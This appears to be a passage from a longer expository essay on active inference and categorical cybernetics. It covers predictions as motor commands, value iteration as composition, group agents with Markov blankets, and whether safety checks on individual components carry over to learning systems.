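Neuroscientists already used the phrase "active inference" for Karl Friston's broader theory. In that theory, an agent has a generative model, which is a model of how hidden states of the world produce its sensations. Variational free energy measures how badly the agent's model and beliefs fit what it senses. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *As One and Many* that the agent can reduce free energy by changing its expectations, or by changing the world and so its sensations.

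### Predictions that serve as commands

*The Anatomy of Inference* describes two possible responses when signals from the muscles contradict the brain's prediction. The brain can give up the prediction, or the error can drive a movement that makes the prediction true. For example, if the brain predicts that an arm hanging still will rise, the error can cause the arm to rise, so the prediction functions as a command.

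In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) argued that this is how the brain normally moves the body. The outgoing connections of the motor cortex resemble those that carry predictions down through the visual system, which would be odd if they carried commands. In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) describe the mechanism. A motor neuron in the spinal cord receives both the predicted muscle signal and the actual one. The difference between them makes the muscle contract, and the net force falls to zero when they match. The brain's confidence in its prediction multiplies the error, so the reflex corrects the error faster when the brain is more confident.

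Optimal control theory, a rival account, needs one model to predict the results of movements and another to work out which commands would achieve a goal. In active inference, reflexes replace the second model. Parr and colleagues also use active inference to interpret disorders. Strokes often leave people with exaggerated reflexes, which would make sense if signals from the cortex normally reduce the reflexes' sensitivity and the stroke cuts off those signals.

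Goals are also predictions. An agent has a preference prior, an expectation about the kinds of sensations it will have. It usually can't revise this expectation, so it can only make its sensations match by acting. To choose between plans, the agent estimates the free energy each would lead to. A plan scores well if it is likely to bring about the preferred sensations or teach the agent something about the world.

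### What the conjecture leaves out

In the CyberCat Institute post, Hedges calls this merging of prediction and control probably the most important of the ideas associated with the term. The conjecture doesn't use that idea, because it concerns learning a model and its inferences at the same time, which a system can do without acting.

| | Only observes | Also acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed model | Passive inference | Planning with a known model |
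| Learned model | Autoencoders, which the conjecture covers | The brain-like system that Hedges hopes to build |

Friston's theory covers both cells on the right, and an agent can be active in his sense without learning anything. A proof of the conjecture would therefore not by itself refute the theory, though it would show that some systems, trained part by part, settle on false beliefs. Friston claims that agents reduce free energy, and a learner with limited inferences can do this while its model gets worse, as the machine with the warning light did when its inferences ignored the light. An agent also holds a prediction that serves as a command even though the prediction is false at first.

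Action may make true beliefs harder to reach. In Hedges's framework, action would enter through the continuation, which turns predictions into observations. An actuator, such as a muscle, carries out predictions by bringing observations closer to them. If the actuator always succeeded completely, the system would observe only what it had predicted and would have no errors from which to correct its model.

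### Planning with a known model

Control can compose when the model is given. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, studied agents that choose an action in each state, receive a reward and move to a new state. A policy fixes the action for every state, and a value function V estimates the total reward that will follow from each state. To improve the estimate, one looks a single step ahead:

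new V(x) = U(x, a) + β × old V(next state)

Here a is the policy's action in state x, U(x, a) is its immediate reward, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

One of their examples is a four-by-four grid with a reward of 1 in the top left corner and nothing elsewhere. Suppose the policy is always to move up, β is 0.9, and the corner's value stays at 1. After one update the cell below the corner has a value of 0.9. After two updates the next cell down has 0.81, and after three the bottom cell has 0.729.

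Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that each update is a composition. They represent one step of the process as a two-way component, much like a Bayesian lens, in which the state moves forward and the payoff moves back. V is the continuation, since it maps each state to the payoff that will follow. The update joins one more step to the front of V, which gives the improved V.

The proof consists of writing out the definitions. The textbook argument that the updates converge relies on each update bringing any two value functions closer together, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto don't know whether their framework can express it. Improving the policy, by switching to the action with the highest estimated payoff, also happens outside the composition. The pieces they join are successive moments in time. They call this "time-like" composition, in contrast to the "space-like" kind that joins separate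 systems. So the result doesn't directly support understanding an agent through its modules.

It also depends on knowing the model. Q-learning estimates the value of actions by trial and error, without access to the rules that produce rewards and new states. The 2022 paper acknowledges that Q-learning is "no longer essentially using the structure". In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) brought Q-learning and its neural-network versions into the framework by adding parameters and data from the environment. They set aside the question of convergence, so their compositional description of the algorithm, like that of Smithe's learning rule, doesn't show whether the agent learns the right answer.

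### Hedges's route to general intelligence

The last part of the 2024 post moves from mathematics to what Hedges calls "hot takes". Hedges imagines a tall stack of kernels and inverses, with the most abstract beliefs at the top. Predictions travel down the stack, becoming more concrete at each level, and inferences from observations travel up. Senses and actuators are both at the bottom. The system carries out its lowest predictions, observes what happens and gradually learns a model of its environment. Hedges expects systems that share an environment to learn models of one another, including of one another's models, because each is part of the others' surroundings.

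Hedges, who is not a neuroscientist, thinks it at least plausible that the mammalian cortex has this structure, with sensory and motor areas both at the base of a rough pyramid. Hedges also predicts that the higher levels will change more slowly. Some anatomical evidence supports the part about movement. The motor cortex has few cells in the layer that elsewhere seems to receive prediction errors from below, and Parr and colleagues take this to mean that the spinal cord resolves most of those errors itself. Because this evidence is about how brains move bodies, it is little help in judging whether an artificial stack of this kind would be intelligent.

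Hedges's boldest claim is that "deep variational reinforcement learning", meaning a system that approximates its inferences with neural networks and learns by acting, is "the only conceptually plausible route" to general intelligence. Hedges adds that none of the collaborators is as optimistic, and that Hedges is the only one in the group who sees no essential role for older symbolic methods.

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are based on large language models. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) says that such systems rival or exceed human experts at tasks like document processing and writing code, while a team of toddlers would probably beat the world champion humanoid robots at football. De Vries proposes active inference as an alternative for robots, but doesn't compare it with existing methods on any benchmark. The success of language models makes the word "only"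 hard to defend, unless "true intelligence", Hedges's private name for the goal, means something these systems lack.

### Groups with a shared boundary

Friston and others apply the theory to groups through the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. If we know the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. In the machine with the warning light, heat separates the fault from the light. Once we know the machine is overheating, the probability of a fault is 0.529 whether the light is on or off. An agent's blanket has sensory states, through which the world affects the agent, and active states, through which the agent affects the world.

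According to Friston's free energy principle, one can describe any system that maintains a boundary called a Markov blanket as minimising free energy. Waade and colleagues, who include Friston, infer that a group with its own blanket is a larger agent with its own generative model. *A Matter of Time* (2026) avoids this inference and treats blankets as a way of redescribing agents, so having a blanket isn't enough to make a system an agent.

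To study how a group's model relates to its members' models, Waade and colleagues simulated a game with three slot-machine arms. One arm gave the usually preferred outcome with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. A sensory agent passed each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, who each voted for an arm. An active agent then picked each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. The sensory and active agents formed the group's boundary, which the researchers set up by hand. They also gave the internal agents accurate odds, so there was nothing to learn.

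They then treated the whole group as one agent and estimated its precision, α, from its outcomes and choices alone. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a higher α picks its favourite arm more reliably.

| Variation | Estimated α of the group |
| --- | --- |
| Identical members | Equal to the members' α |
| Members with different α | Rises with the members' average, but less than proportionally |
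| The arm with the most votes always wins | Rises much faster, especially in large groups |
| Members with different preferences | Much lower |

They conclude that the relation between the two levels is "non-trivial" even in this simple game. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent with α = 1 picks the good arm 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, while an agent with α = 0 picks the good arm a third of the time. Together they average 66%. A single agent with α = 0.5 would pick the good arm 83% of the time, and it would take an α of about 0.29 to match the pair.

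The choice probabilities therefore compose, although α does not. Waade and colleagues call the group's model emergent, but the group's behaviour here is not emergent in Hedges's sense, because it follows from the members and the voting rule. The model fitted to the group can also mislead about its members. As the last row of the table shows, it will represent their disagreement as random choice even if each member knows exactly what it wants.

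Others have since looked for general conditions under which many agents behave as one. De Vries argues that they can if they are suitably coupled and described coarsely enough. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) derives such conditions for networks of digital twins, which are software counterparts of physical devices, along with bounds on their free energy when they join. Neither result conflicts with the conjecture, since a group can behave as one agent and keep its free energy within a bound while believing something false.

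### Managers and interfaces

Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, asks how to model a person getting on a bicycle. A fixed Markov blanket doesn't suit this case because the boundary between the agent and the world changes. Smithe replaces it with an interface, which specifies what the agent can output and which inputs it can receive in each situation. For example, a person receives different inputs with closed eyes than with open ones.

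An agent consists of a generative model and a controller, which infers the current state and chooses actions. A "manager" agent can join several lower-level agents into one. Suppose a manager coordinates two robot arms that lift a box. It turns the high-level action "lift" into an action for each arm and generates the observations that each arm works from. The arms send back their predictions and chosen actions, which the manager uses to update its own state and beliefs. From outside, the manager and arms form a single agent with a single interface, which another manager can use as a part.

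Models and controllers compose in Smithe's framework, and the interfaces ensure that each signal has the right form for its destination, but not that the beliefs are accurate. The controller must have the same kinds of inputs and outputs as Bayesian inference, but it need not compute the correct posterior, so well-formed agents can join into a well-formed agent that is wrong about the world. Smithe hopes engineers will be able to state goals and safety constraints in formal logic, check agents' policies against them, and pass them down from managers to lower agents. The paper is an extended abstract on work in progress and demonstrates none of this on a working system.

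### A safe component in a larger system

In a CyberCat post of January 2024, Jade Master asks when a component that is safe alone stays safe inside a larger system. Each component is a machine with a set of states, some of which its owner considers safe. To test a component alone, one lists its starting states, adds every state the component can reach from those in one step, and repeats until no new states appear. The component is safe if the final list contains no unsafe states.

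For example, a boiler might have the states cool, warm and hot, of which only hot is unsafe. Alone, it moves only between cool and warm, so it is safe. But if it is connected to a pump that it can switch off when warm, and the stopped pump can make it hot, the boiler is no longer safe. The dangerous path leaves the boiler, passes through the pump and returns, much like the zig-zag path that Hedges used to illustrate emergence.

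The whole network may have too many states to repeat the test on it, so Master proposes a theorem that uses the network's structure instead. Under this theorem, a component stays safe if and only if every route from that component back to itself takes the component's starting states to safe ones. Following a route's links in order gives the route's effect, so the sets of states that each link can reach compose. Master describes the proof as "half-completed", and the post doesn't explain how to check the infinitely many routes in a network with a loop. The machines never learn. If they did, changing one link would mean rechecking every route that uses it.

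### Checking the parts of a system that learns

None of this work settles whether parts that learn together will reach true beliefs. If Hedges's conjecture holds, checking each learned part alone does not show what the whole will believe. For example, in the machine with the warning light, an inverse of ψ fitted partway through training would pass any test that used the prior from that point in training, but would be wrong in the finished system.

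This applies to systems that are still learning. Once training stops, the kernels and their inverses are fixed, and the Bayesian chain rule applies again. An engineer could then check a finished chain part by part, if each test used the right prior, and separately check whether the learned model fits the world. If a system keeps learning in use, a test result for one part may no longer hold after another part changes.

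Hedges's 2017 view that emergence blocks scientific understanding is in tension with the 2024 hope that it will produce intelligence. Both could be true, but then nobody could explain such a system's intelligence from its parts. The 2024 post mentions the earlier idea in one sentence and draws no conclusion about safety.
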